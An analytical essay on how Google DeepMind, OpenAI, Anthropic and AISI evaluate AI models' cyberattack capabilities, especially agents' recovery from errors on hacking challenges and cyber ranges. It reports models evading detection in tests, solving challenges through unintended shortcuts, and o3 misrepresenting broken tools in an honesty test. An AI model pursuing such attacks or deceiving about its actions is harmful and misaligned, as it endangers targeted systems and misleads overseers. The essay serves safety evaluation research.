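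Only this suite could be used to compare Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 with later models, because the settings Google DeepMind lists for its newer benchmark start with Gemini 2.0. But by mid-2025 the suite had largely stopped showing differences between generations. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 easy challenges, 11 medium ones and 1 hard one. Google DeepMind concluded that the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the hard ones were still too difficult, so the suite gave "little signal" about progress since Gemini 2.0.

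That gap in difficulty also makes the suite a poor test of recovery, because it probably has few challenges that a model solves in only some of its attempts.

The technical report's one comparison with Gemini 1.5 comes from outside testers, who found a marked increase in ability from Gemini 1.5 Pro to an early version of 2.5 Pro. They tried to include noisy data, limited information and active defences in their simulated networks, which would all force an agent to deal with setbacks. Google DeepMind summarised their conclusion without giving scores or describing any failed run.

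### From whole attacks to key skills

The newer benchmark comes from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argued that existing tests covered some phases of an attack and neglected others, such as avoiding detection. They also thought defenders could learn little from a high CTF score about what to protect. They proposed an alternative that starts from the cost of attacks.

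Google DeepMind first chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It then divided attacks into seven standard stages and looked for the ones that required the most resources. It focused its tests on those stages because more people could carry out a whole attack if AI greatly reduced the resources needed for one of them.

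To check their choice of stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks without AI. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the means of attack) | 9 | 36% |
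| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The estimates are rough. One or two experts made each one, and all ten experts worked for the same company.

Finally, the researchers selected 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. In later reports, Google DeepMind calls this set the key skills benchmark and groups the skills into reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack).

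This design suits a decision about risk, because a model's help with one expensive stage of an attack could matter even if the model can't carry out the whole attack. It is less suited to studying recovery, because many of the challenges test one skill in isolation and the agent doesn't have to deal with mistakes it made in earlier stages.

### Why Gemini 2.0 Flash failed

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each attempt, the model could run up to 30 shell commands, one at a time, and saw the result of each before choosing the next. The researchers used their own harness and one from Pattern Labs.

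The paper gives two totals for the challenges solved. One is 12 of 50, with six easy challenges and no hard ones. The other is 11 of 50, with four easy challenges and one hard one. The second is probably right, because it matches the paper's list of solved challenges. It also fits the results by skill:

| Skill | Share solved | A count that would fit | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
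| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | tasks rarely need a long series of perfectly written commands |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | none |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 | none |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% | 1 of 16 | the model relied on generic strategies |

The counts in the third column are reconstructed, but they add up to 11 of 50. By these counts, the groups are so small that one more solved exploitation challenge would have doubled the score for that skill.

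The researchers sorted the most common failures into two groups. In the first, which they called long-range syntactic accuracy, the model often made simple mistakes in its commands, such as using the wrong option or one that didn't exist. They reasoned that a longer task gives the model more chances for such mistakes.

However, a mistyped command doesn't have to end an attempt. It usually produces an error message, so it is one of the easiest failures to notice. If these mistakes often led to failed attempts, the model must have fixed them unreliably or used too many of its 30 interactions fixing them. The first would be a weakness in recovery, while the second could be partly due to the tight limit on interactions. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two.

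The second group was failures of strategic reasoning. The model tended to fall back on generic attacks, as Claude 3 Opus had, or in some cases got "stuck in a loop of trying subtle variants of the same strategies". The loops are clear failures of recovery because the model detected that its attack had failed but changed only the details and kept the same strategy. Rodriguez and colleagues thought these tendencies could help explain the low scores on medium and hard challenges, which require more creativity.

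This analysis is among the most systematic that the three developers have published. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card also linked failures to types of challenge, but Rodriguez and colleagues grouped failures by cause and published a success rate for most of the challenges that the model solved. They did not report how many failed attempts fell into each group, so we can't tell whether bad syntax or bad strategy was the bigger problem. We also can't tell how often the model escaped from a loop.

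### The same task with and without information

Some challenges came in two versions, one in which the agent could see exactly how the defences detected intruders and one in which it couldn't. The success rates for the two versions can be compared, though the paper doesn't do so.

| Task | Detection method visible | Detection method hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a flag, avoiding detection of suspicious processes | 50% | 5% |
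| Encrypt files, avoiding detection of suspicious processes | 44% | 10% |
| Search for a flag, avoiding a security monitoring system | 10% | 10% |

When the detection method is hidden, an agent has to guess what will give it away and learn from being caught. Gemini 2.0 Flash did far worse under those conditions in the first two tasks. The model may be poor at learning from failure, but this result doesn't prove it. An agent that can see the method makes fewer mistakes, and being caught may have ended the attempt before the model could adapt.

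In the third task, hiding the method made no difference. The monitoring system may have been so hard to avoid that knowing how it worked didn't help. The result could also be due to chance, since the model had about 25 attempts per challenge on average, and a 10% success rate would mean only two or three successes.

The table also shows that the model succeeded on a narrow range of tasks. Apart from two basic challenges that only checked whether it could follow instructions, it solved nine, six of which were the searching and encrypting tasks above.

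The paper reports an overall success rate of about 16% (209 of 1,270 attempts), but averaging the published rates over all 50 challenges gives less than 10%, even if the model never failed the two basic ones. The easier challenges therefore probably had more attempts, which raised the overall rate.

### Solved counts from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3

With Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added the key skills benchmark to its regular tests and dropped the two basic challenges, leaving 48. It ran the older suite alongside the new benchmark until Gemini 3. In the table, the three figures in each group are for easy, medium and hard challenges, in that order.

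| Model | Older suite | Key skills benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025 | not in the paper | 4 or 6 of 8; 4 of 28; 0 or 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 74 of 76; 11 of 13; 1 of 13 | 7 of 8; 14 of 28; 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 73 of 76; 13 of 13; 3 of 13 | 6 of 8; 17 of 28; 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | retired | 11 of 12 hard |

*Gemini 2.5*, the technical report, misleadingly describes 2.5 Pro as unable to "consistently complete roughly half" of the medium and hard challenges. A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the model failed every attempt at 34 of the 66 medium and hard challenges across both suites. It may also have been inconsistent on the 32 it did solve, but the report doesn't give success rates for them.

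The rise from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro is large, especially on medium and hard challenges. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't report whether 2.5 Pro still made the same syntax mistakes or got stuck in the same loops, so the cause is unclear.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that it did better than the 2.5 Pro models on a revised set of key skills challenges, a few of which Google DeepMind had made more realistic and therefore harder since June. In the published counts, Deep Think and 2.5 Pro both solved 27 of 48 challenges, and Deep Think solved two fewer hard ones, but the 2.5 Pro count comes from the June report, which used the easier version.

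Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 models. The score of 6 is the same as in June, before the challenges were revised. Perhaps 2.5 Pro also solved six of the revised challenges when it had more attempts. If Google DeepMind instead carried over the old figure, the real gain on identical challenges could be larger than five.

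Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved. They also thought the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier. Without those two, the score would be 9 of 12, still well above 6. Anthropic had left a similar question open when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a flag through a shortcut.

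### Different attempts, steps and tools

Google DeepMind warns that differences in testing prevent "a strict apples-to-apples comparison" across its models. An appendix describes those differences in unusual detail. Its table lists the number of attempts and the chance that a hypothetical challenge with a 3% success rate per attempt would count as solved.

| Model | Attempts per key skills challenge | Chance that the 3% challenge counts as solved |
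|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 26% to 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, hard challenges | 50 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | nearly 100% |

Part of the gain from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 could therefore come from extra attempts. Extra attempts can't explain the gain from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, because 3 Pro had fewer. The appendix says Gemini 3 Pro benefited from more attempts than earlier generations, but this is true for only some of those generations.

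The 100 attempts for 2.5 Pro may also cover more than one model. In the August card, Google DeepMind gave 50 attempts to each of two versions of 2.5 Pro. If it later pooled those attempts, a challenge that only one version could solve would count as solved for both.

The other differences favour Gemini 3 Pro and affect recovery more directly. Earlier models had 40 steps per attempt. Gemini 3 Pro had more, though the appendix doesn't give the number, so it could make more repairs. It also had a web search tool and a tool for reading long files, which no earlier model had. It is unlikely to have found solutions to Pattern Labs' private challenges online, but it could have looked up error messages or command options, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had often got wrong.

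The harness also helped with recovery by prompting the model, before each step, to summarize what it had just observed and check whether its strategy still made sense. This directly addresses the problem of an agent that keeps trying variants of a failed attack. If Gemini 3 Pro got stuck less often, the prompt might be part of the reason. The harness for Gemini 2.5 also prompted the model to think about its plans and adjust them, so this help was not entirely new.

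When the model produced a badly formed tool call, the harness returned the error and let it try again, up to five times, before the step counted as failed. These retries remove the type of failure METR had considered spurious in its tests of o1. They probably wouldn't catch the mistakes Gemini 2.0 Flash made, because a correctly formatted call can still contain a command with the wrong option, which the agent would need another step to fix.

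A fair test of recovery would rerun Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro's tools, steps and harness. Google DeepMind says it didn't keep conditions constant because it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately than about preserving a historical record, since older models are further from being dangerous. That priority is reasonable for safety decisions, but it means the 11 of 12 result reflects the test setup as well as the model.

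### Eleven single skills and no complete attack

Google DeepMind expected the first set of key skills challenges to become too easy, so it had the same outside firm build a second, harder set. Each of the 13 new challenges simulates a whole attack. An agent might have to explore, exploit a weakness, map the network behind it, and then exploit another.

Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from beginning to end, although it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges that tested one skill at a time. Irregular's results for GPT-5.2-Codex showed a similar gap.

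The two results could come from ordinary unreliability, though the more obvious explanation is that the model can do each part but can't put them together. If each attack has four stages and the model succeeds at any one of them 15% of the time, it would almost certainly solve a one-stage challenge in 75 attempts. But it would complete all four stages in only 0.05% of attempts, so even with 75 attempts it would have about a 4% chance of solving a given four-stage challenge. It would fail all 13 about 61% of the time.

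Recovery could change this. If the same model could make ten independent tries at each stage within one attempt, it would get through a stage 80% of the time and through all four 42% of the time. With 75 attempts, it would almost certainly solve every challenge. Real tries aren't independent, and one failure can set off an alarm or use up the remaining steps. Even so, a model that had usable skills at every stage, had plenty of chances to try again and learned from its failures would be unlikely to solve none of the challenges, so at least one of those conditions must have been missing.

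Google DeepMind's results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro lacked the skill or was unreliable. The company called the results preliminary and reported neither the number of attempts nor how many stages the model completed. Milestones like those in OpenAI's early range tests would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that always stopped at the first weakness probably lacked the skill, while one that stopped at different stages in different runs would look more like the unreliable model in the example.

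Outside testers similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro was weaker on hard tasks than on easy ones, though it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as using standard tools.

### What the early-warning threshold means

Google DeepMind uses these tests to decide whether a model is near a critical capability level, the point where it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company considers it unlikely that any model will reach the critical level before the next regular test.

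Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to pass the alert threshold for cyber uplift, or help given to human attackers. *Gemini 2.5* warns that a revision in the following months could reach the critical level. In response, the company planned more frequent testing and sped up its work on safeguards. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold, but neither reached the critical level.

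None of the three reports gives the score that triggers the alert. If the alert depended only on the hard key skills challenges, the threshold could be no higher than 4 of 12, because Deep Think reached it with that score. But experts also review the results before the company decides, and the company revised its framework in September 2025, so the threshold may have changed between models.

That revision changed the critical level itself. To reach it, Gemini 2.5 had to cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, while Gemini 3 Pro had to give attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Not reached" therefore refers to a different threshold in each report.

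Passing the alert threshold is also weak evidence about recovery. A model that succeeds in preparing an exploit once in 50 attempts can save an attacker a lot of money, as long as failed attempts are cheap and go unnoticed. The same model could be very bad at completing an attack on its own. The older framework had a separate cyber autonomy level for attacks that a model could largely automate. Recovery matters much more for that level, but Google DeepMind listed only the uplift level in its results for Gemini 3 Pro.

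### Transcripts that the reports don't describe

Google DeepMind has read transcripts of its later models' hacking attempts. For Deep Think, it wrote that experts used individual runs as well as scores to judge the model's risk. For Gemini 3 Pro, it sampled transcripts from its agentic tests and used automated analysis to look for 12 kinds of failure, including invented information, trouble calling tools, and error messages from the test environment.

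Those checks were meant to find bugs and spurious failures in the tests. Counts of each kind of failure across several models would also come close to the record that the cards lack, but Google DeepMind published no such counts and named only three of the 12 kinds.

The reports from Gemini 2.5 onwards also leave out the success rates for individual challenges and the two groups of common failures, both of which Rodriguez and colleagues published for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They don't name Pattern Labs as the source of the challenges either. The research paper covers no model after Gemini 2.0 Flash, so no Google DeepMind document describes the failures of two generations in the same terms.

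Google DeepMind's reports gave less detail in 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reported that the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and again passed the alert threshold but not the critical level. It gave no count of solved challenges. It also reported that Deep Think mode performed considerably worse once the cost of running it was taken into account, and seemed no more capable even with a lot of computation. One possible reason is that comparing more ideas in advance can't replace finding out how the target responds. For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind lists scores on other cyber tests, including CWE-Bench v2 and SEC-bench Pro, but these results can't extend the key skills series.

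## Deciding which comparisons between generations hold

A claim that one model handles failure better than its predecessor is only as good as the match between the two tests behind it. Seven questions cover most of what can differ:

1. Are the tasks the same, including any repairs to them?
2. Did both models get the same number of attempts, scored in the same way?
3. Did each attempt have the same round budget?
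4. Did both models use the same harness?
5. Did they get the same help?
6. Which version of each model did the developer test, and was it the one it released?
7. Did the developer run the older model again, or copy its old score?

The last question matters most because a developer that reruns the older model will usually give both models the same tasks, tools and limits, which settles most of the other questions.

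A comparison between models tested under different conditions can still be useful once we work out which model the difference favours. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had fewer attempts per challenge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but more steps in each attempt. The number of attempts therefore can't explain its lead, but the extra steps might.

These effects can be much larger than the gap between two generations. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, gives two examples from tests of AI research skills. Anthropic reported 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of research tasks, but METR had already got 0.51 with the older model on the same tasks, so the testers' methods made ten times as much difference as the change of model. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its scores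 to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Small features of a harness can affect recovery directly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how the way a harness delivers an error message affects whether the agent retries, fixes the problem or stops. A plugin for Google's agent toolkit goes further by retrying a failed tool up to three times and adding advice on what went wrong.

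Even when models are tested with the same budget, the measured improvement between them can depend on how large that budget is. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, estimated the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when each attempt could use 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than when it could use 2.5 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so a test with a small budget can hide improvements in how well models recover from errors.

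AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Changing the tasks could therefore change which model scores higher.

### Three comparisons put to the test

| | o3 and GPT-5, cyber range | o1-preview and o3, CTFs | Claude Opus 4 and o3, each developer's CTFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | same five scenarios | same set, but OpenAI repaired under 10% | different |
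| Attempts | 30 trials each | 12, against pass@12 from 16 | 30, against pass@12 from 16 |
| Round budget | no figure | 60 rounds, against no figure | no figure |
| Harness | apparently the same | unclear | different |
| Help | same two conditions | none | none |
| Older model rerun | yes | no, score carried over | not applicable |

The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is the fairest of the three. However, OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models, so the o3 it tested in August 2025 may differ from the one it tested in April.

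A fair test can still be uninformative if both models score zero. Neither o3 nor gpt-5-thinking solved any scenario without help, so the results show no improvement in completing an attack and can't show whether recovery improved. If gpt-5-thinking's true success rate had risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, it would still have had about a 22% chance of failing all 150 trials. Milestones might have revealed progress short of a full solution, but OpenAI had dropped them by then. The slightly better results gpt-5-thinking got with hints are too few to add much.

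OpenAI lists o4-mini as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its August range results don't include o4-mini. In April, o4-mini failed both original scenarios even with hints and the generous pass@12 metric. In August, gpt-5-thinking-mini with hints solved one of them consistently and the other in some trials. The rerun of o3 provides a rough control. Its results were similar in April and August, so the test probably hadn't become much easier in between.

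Comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini gives evidence of a real improvement in carrying out a plan. The comparison is also relevant to recovery, since o4-mini reached the last step of the simpler scenario in April but got the exploit wrong. However, gpt-5-thinking-mini may have got that step right the first time, without having to recover from an error.

The professional CTF score rose from 16% for o1-preview to 59% for o3. If professional challenges made up at least half of the set, OpenAI's repairs could have added at most 20 points to o1-preview's score, which would still leave it 23 points below o3's.

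Changes to the harness or the round limit could account for part of those 23 points. In late 2024, an unexplained change in OpenAI's method had more than doubled the score of the same model, o1-preview. The scores are therefore good evidence that o3 was better at these challenges, but poor evidence of how much better. They don't show that o3 recovered from errors better, and OpenAI had stopped commenting on failed strategies in CTFs by the time it tested o3. The risk ratings don't help either, because OpenAI switched to a new version of its Preparedness Framework with the o3 card.

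The third comparison fails on almost every question. Claude Opus 4 solved 53% of Anthropic's challenges in May 2025, and o3 scored 59% on OpenAI's professional ones in April, but the two sets of challenges share only their format, so the percentages can't be compared directly. Irregular's results for the two models are closer, at 31 of 48 for Opus 4 and 23 of 36 for o3, but they also come from sets of different sizes. The only evidence on recovery that covers both developers' models is qualitative. Irregular saw that minor setbacks threw off both o3 and the Claude 4 models.

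### What each developer discloses

The following matrix covers hacking tests in the system cards and the research papers behind them.

| | Attempts | Round budget | Failure counts | Milestones | Transcripts | Reruns of older models | Model version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes, from GPT-4o | for CTFs until January 2025 | none; causes listed in the gpt-oss paper | April and July 2025 | short accounts and one excerpt | some, as on the GPT-5 range; some scores copied | sometimes, as with "near-final" o1 |
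| Anthropic | yes, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | context windows for CyberGym | none; causes described for Claude 3 and 3.7 | none; share of assets obtained for Sonnet 4.5 | several for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | some, as on the Sonnet 4.5 ranges | release name |
| Google DeepMind | yes, with a comparison across models | 30 or 40 steps for earlier models; no number for Gemini 3 Pro | none; causes grouped for Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | staff read them, but the reports don't describe them | Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025; unclear for Gemini 3 | sometimes, as with experimental 2.0 Flash |

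For every column except failure counts, at least one of the three developers has disclosed something. This shows that disclosure is possible, so most of the gaps in those columns come from developers' choices about what to publish.

Comparing how two models recover from errors requires several of these columns for both models, and no developer provides that. OpenAI published milestones before it introduced the 2025 reruns on five scenarios. Anthropic published its best transcripts in one card and then changed the challenges. Google DeepMind has the clearest table of attempts, but its only detailed account of failures covers a model that predates the table's main comparisons.

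### The wrong o1, and other criticism

A dispute over the o1 card shows why the column for the model version matters. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier version of o1 than the one it released. He had noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, which made little sense for a model that users found better.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed much of this in public replies that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI had run the risk tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

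His complaint that OpenAI hadn't disclosed this in the card is slightly overstated. OpenAI had called the tested model near-final and warned that the production model's numbers might vary. But readers couldn't tell from the warning that the difference could reverse the order of two models.

The scores and the remark that o1 sometimes failed to pivot both describe a version of o1 that most users never had. A model that follows instructions poorly may waste rounds on badly formed commands, and the released version may have done this less. If so, comparing a later model with the tested o1 would overstate its improvement over the released one.

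Stein-Perlman criticizes all three companies more broadly for publishing results without explaining why those results imply that a model is safe, or what result would change their minds. He points out that OpenAI considered its models not successful enough at professional CTFs even though deep research had scored 70%. He says it did so without internet access, but it scored 70% with browsing and 47% without. His criticism still holds, because OpenAI didn't say what score would be high enough.

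The ChatGPT agent card of July 2025 also lacks a stated threshold. OpenAI judged the system to be below High in cybersecurity, but readers can't tell from the card which CTF or range result would have changed that judgement. It is also hard to tell whether a change in the tests affected the decision.

### Lower bounds and secrecy

Two scores can both be valid lower bounds and still rank the models in the wrong order. OpenAI's usual reply to doubts about its testing, that the scores are lower bounds, is therefore reasonable for one model but doesn't justify comparing two. Suppose an older model scores 20% in a system card and could reach 50% with the best possible setup, while a newer model scores 35% and could reach 45%. The published scores put the newer model ahead, although the older one could score higher.

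Mowshowitz objects to the reply for a different reason. He argues that a lower bound is the wrong kind of estimate even for a single model, because a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most the model could do.

Roon offered another defence, that the tests are meant to certify that models aren't dangerous rather than to measure their capabilities strictly. That explains why OpenAI might not rerun a test for a slightly better checkpoint, and Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for changing its conditions. The tests' purpose is also a good reason not to treat the cards as a record of progress.

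Developers could also reply that more detail could help attackers. OpenAI makes this argument in the GPT-5 card about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It leaves out some of its defences "due to the adversarial nature" of these attacks. The argument would also be persuasive for some details of hacking tests, because a full transcript may contain a working attack, and publishing a private challenge would spoil it as a test of later models.

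The security argument for withholding details is much weaker for failure counts and budgets. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that each attempt had 60 rounds, or that a model repeated a failed strategy in 30% of its unsuccessful attempts. An attacker who saw such a count might prompt the model to try something else, but anyone who used the model for an afternoon would probably think of that. OpenAI and Anthropic have already described these weaknesses in words.

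AISI's practice suggests which test details to publish and which to keep private. It publishes token limits and numbers of attempts, but keeps its exact system prompt private because publishing it might make future tests less valid. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI asks other evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that reached a limit.

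AISI has also shown that researchers can count kinds of failure. Its paper *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 CTFs. The models came from two developers, which AISI did not name, and dated from February 2024 to May 2025. On ten challenges that no model solved, three of the older models spent 20% to 60% of their messages declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or giving the user instructions. The newest model from each developer almost never did this.

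That is good evidence that newer models gave up less often. It doesn't show that they used their persistence well, and the newest model from one developer tended to waver between approaches. AISI suggests the same kind of analysis could track progress in error correction, but it didn't measure this. It also found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which would make its low score useless as evidence about recovery.

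AISI used another language model to check each message for such statements. This cost only about £300 for ten failed attempts from each of the nine models.

### One range for many models

AISI's cyber range is the clearest alternative to the developers' own comparisons. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that the agent starts without login details.

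AISI runs successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on this range and reports the average number of steps they complete. Its chart plots that average against the tokens used, along with the best and worst run at each point. The budgets still differ somewhat:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
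| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

According to AISI, no model it tested has finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so the two oldest models had little chance of finishing. A fair comparison of all nine models should use the steps each had completed by 10 million tokens. AISI's chart allows this comparison because it shows more than a single score for each model.

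Continued gains from a larger budget are some evidence that a model recovers from errors, as in the US institute's test of o1. AISI reports that earlier models often levelled off quickly in its cyber tests because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Since November 2025, newer models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

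AISI's comparison is some of the best evidence that recovery improved across developers, because it tested older and newer models on the same tasks. But AISI names three difficulties together, and its curves don't show them separately. The models also had a compaction tool, and AISI couldn't work out how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the models.

The averages on the 32-step range need care too. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18:

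(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from its three complete runs. One possible explanation is that an obstacle about halfway through stopped most runs by both models, but Mythos Preview sometimes got past it. If so, the most useful evidence about recovery would be what happened there in all ten runs. AISI's chart marks important milestones, but the average, best and worst runs can't show how each attempt got past them.

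AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI's post doesn't explain the difference.) The rise from three successes to six between the Mythos Preview checkpoints could be luck. If the two were equally able and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before, so some improvement is likely. As with o1, the model's name isn't enough to identify which version a tester measured.

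The range, like OpenAI's, has no active defenders, so an agent can repeat a noisy approach without penalty. This makes recovering from errors easier than it would be in a real attack. AISI says it plans to build ranges with monitoring and live responses.

### Measuring recovery directly

Four measures would test recovery more directly than anything in the developers' cards:

- the number of failed steps per run
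- the share of those failures that the agent repaired or got round
- the number of rounds it spent on each repair
- its success rate after the tester plants a fault

The first three require only transcripts and consistent rules for reading them. If an agent fails at eight steps in a run and recovers from six of them in 18 rounds, it has recovered from 75% of its failures and averaged three rounds per recovery. The rules would need to define a recovery as completing the failed step or achieving its purpose another way. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 4 would get credit for creating a missing folder, even though it then abandoned the script it had meant to save there.

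*PentestEval* (2025) comes close to measuring the share of errors that agents repair. A model gets up to five chances to revise a failed attack, and the benchmark counts how many failed attacks the model repairs. This covers one stage of a hacking attempt, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the whole plan is wrong.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) sorts the failures in 200 transcripts by cause. On tasks with one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On a network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools. Some agents committed to one path too early, and others kept exploring without ever attacking. The same count for two generations of models would show whether a higher score came from better tools or better decisions.

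The share of natural failures that a model repairs can fall as models improve, because better models make fewer easy mistakes. If an older model makes eight easy mistakes and two hard ones, and repairs only the easy ones, it repairs 80% of its mistakes. A newer model that makes only the same two hard mistakes and fixes one of them repairs 50%, although it is better at both avoiding errors and repairing hard ones.

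*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older penetration-testing agent with a newer one and is an extreme case of this problem. The older agent kept guessing passwords for about ten cycles and repeated analysis it had already done. The newer one succeeded in every valid trial on the benchmark targets, so it had no stalled runs to use in comparing how the two recovered.

Planted faults avoid this problem by giving every model the same failure. *UndoBench* (2026) runs each of 36 business workflows with and without a fault to separate a model's ability to recover from its ability to do the task. For example, if an older model's success rate falls from 50% in normal runs to 40% in runs with a fault, it keeps four fifths of its successes. A newer model that falls from 80% to 56% keeps only seven tenths, even though it scores higher in both conditions.

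The most detailed test of this kind separates noticing a fault from responding to it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted one fault per run in ordinary office and computing tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Some faults produced an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected one of its inputs. In another condition, the tool returned a believable but wrong value. Later calls worked normally. Six models completed 1,920 trials.

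Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The wrong values resemble the library agent's count of zero, which also came without an error message. A hacking test that counts only error messages would miss such failures.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but their recovery rates were no different. These results don't fit well with the developers' claim that reasoning models learn to recognise their mistakes, though they come from short, general tasks with limited reasoning budgets. They also suggest that frequent changes of plan are not a reliable sign of recovery.

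In the tests, two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a different outcome after a fault might not be caused by the fault. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. A developer using planted faults to compare hacking agents would also need several normal runs of each task as a baseline.

A fair comparison between generations would also need faults hard enough to separate strong models. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) planted tool errors in software-project tasks and tested whether advice on recovery helped. In the main experiment, the advice changed success rates by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder. Advice in a harness can therefore help one model, harm another or make no difference. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, but the two stronger models already completed every recoverable case,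 so the faults were too easy to separate them.

These planted-fault tests don't involve hacking, but OpenAI already uses a similar method to test honesty. It disabled GPT-5's browsing tools or made them return error codes, then checked whether the model misrepresented what had happened. In this test, o3 was deceptive in 61% of responses and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. To test recovery, OpenAI could plant such a fault in a cyber range, leave another route to the objective open, and record whether the agent noticed the problem, how many rounds it spent on the problem, and whether it still reached the objective.
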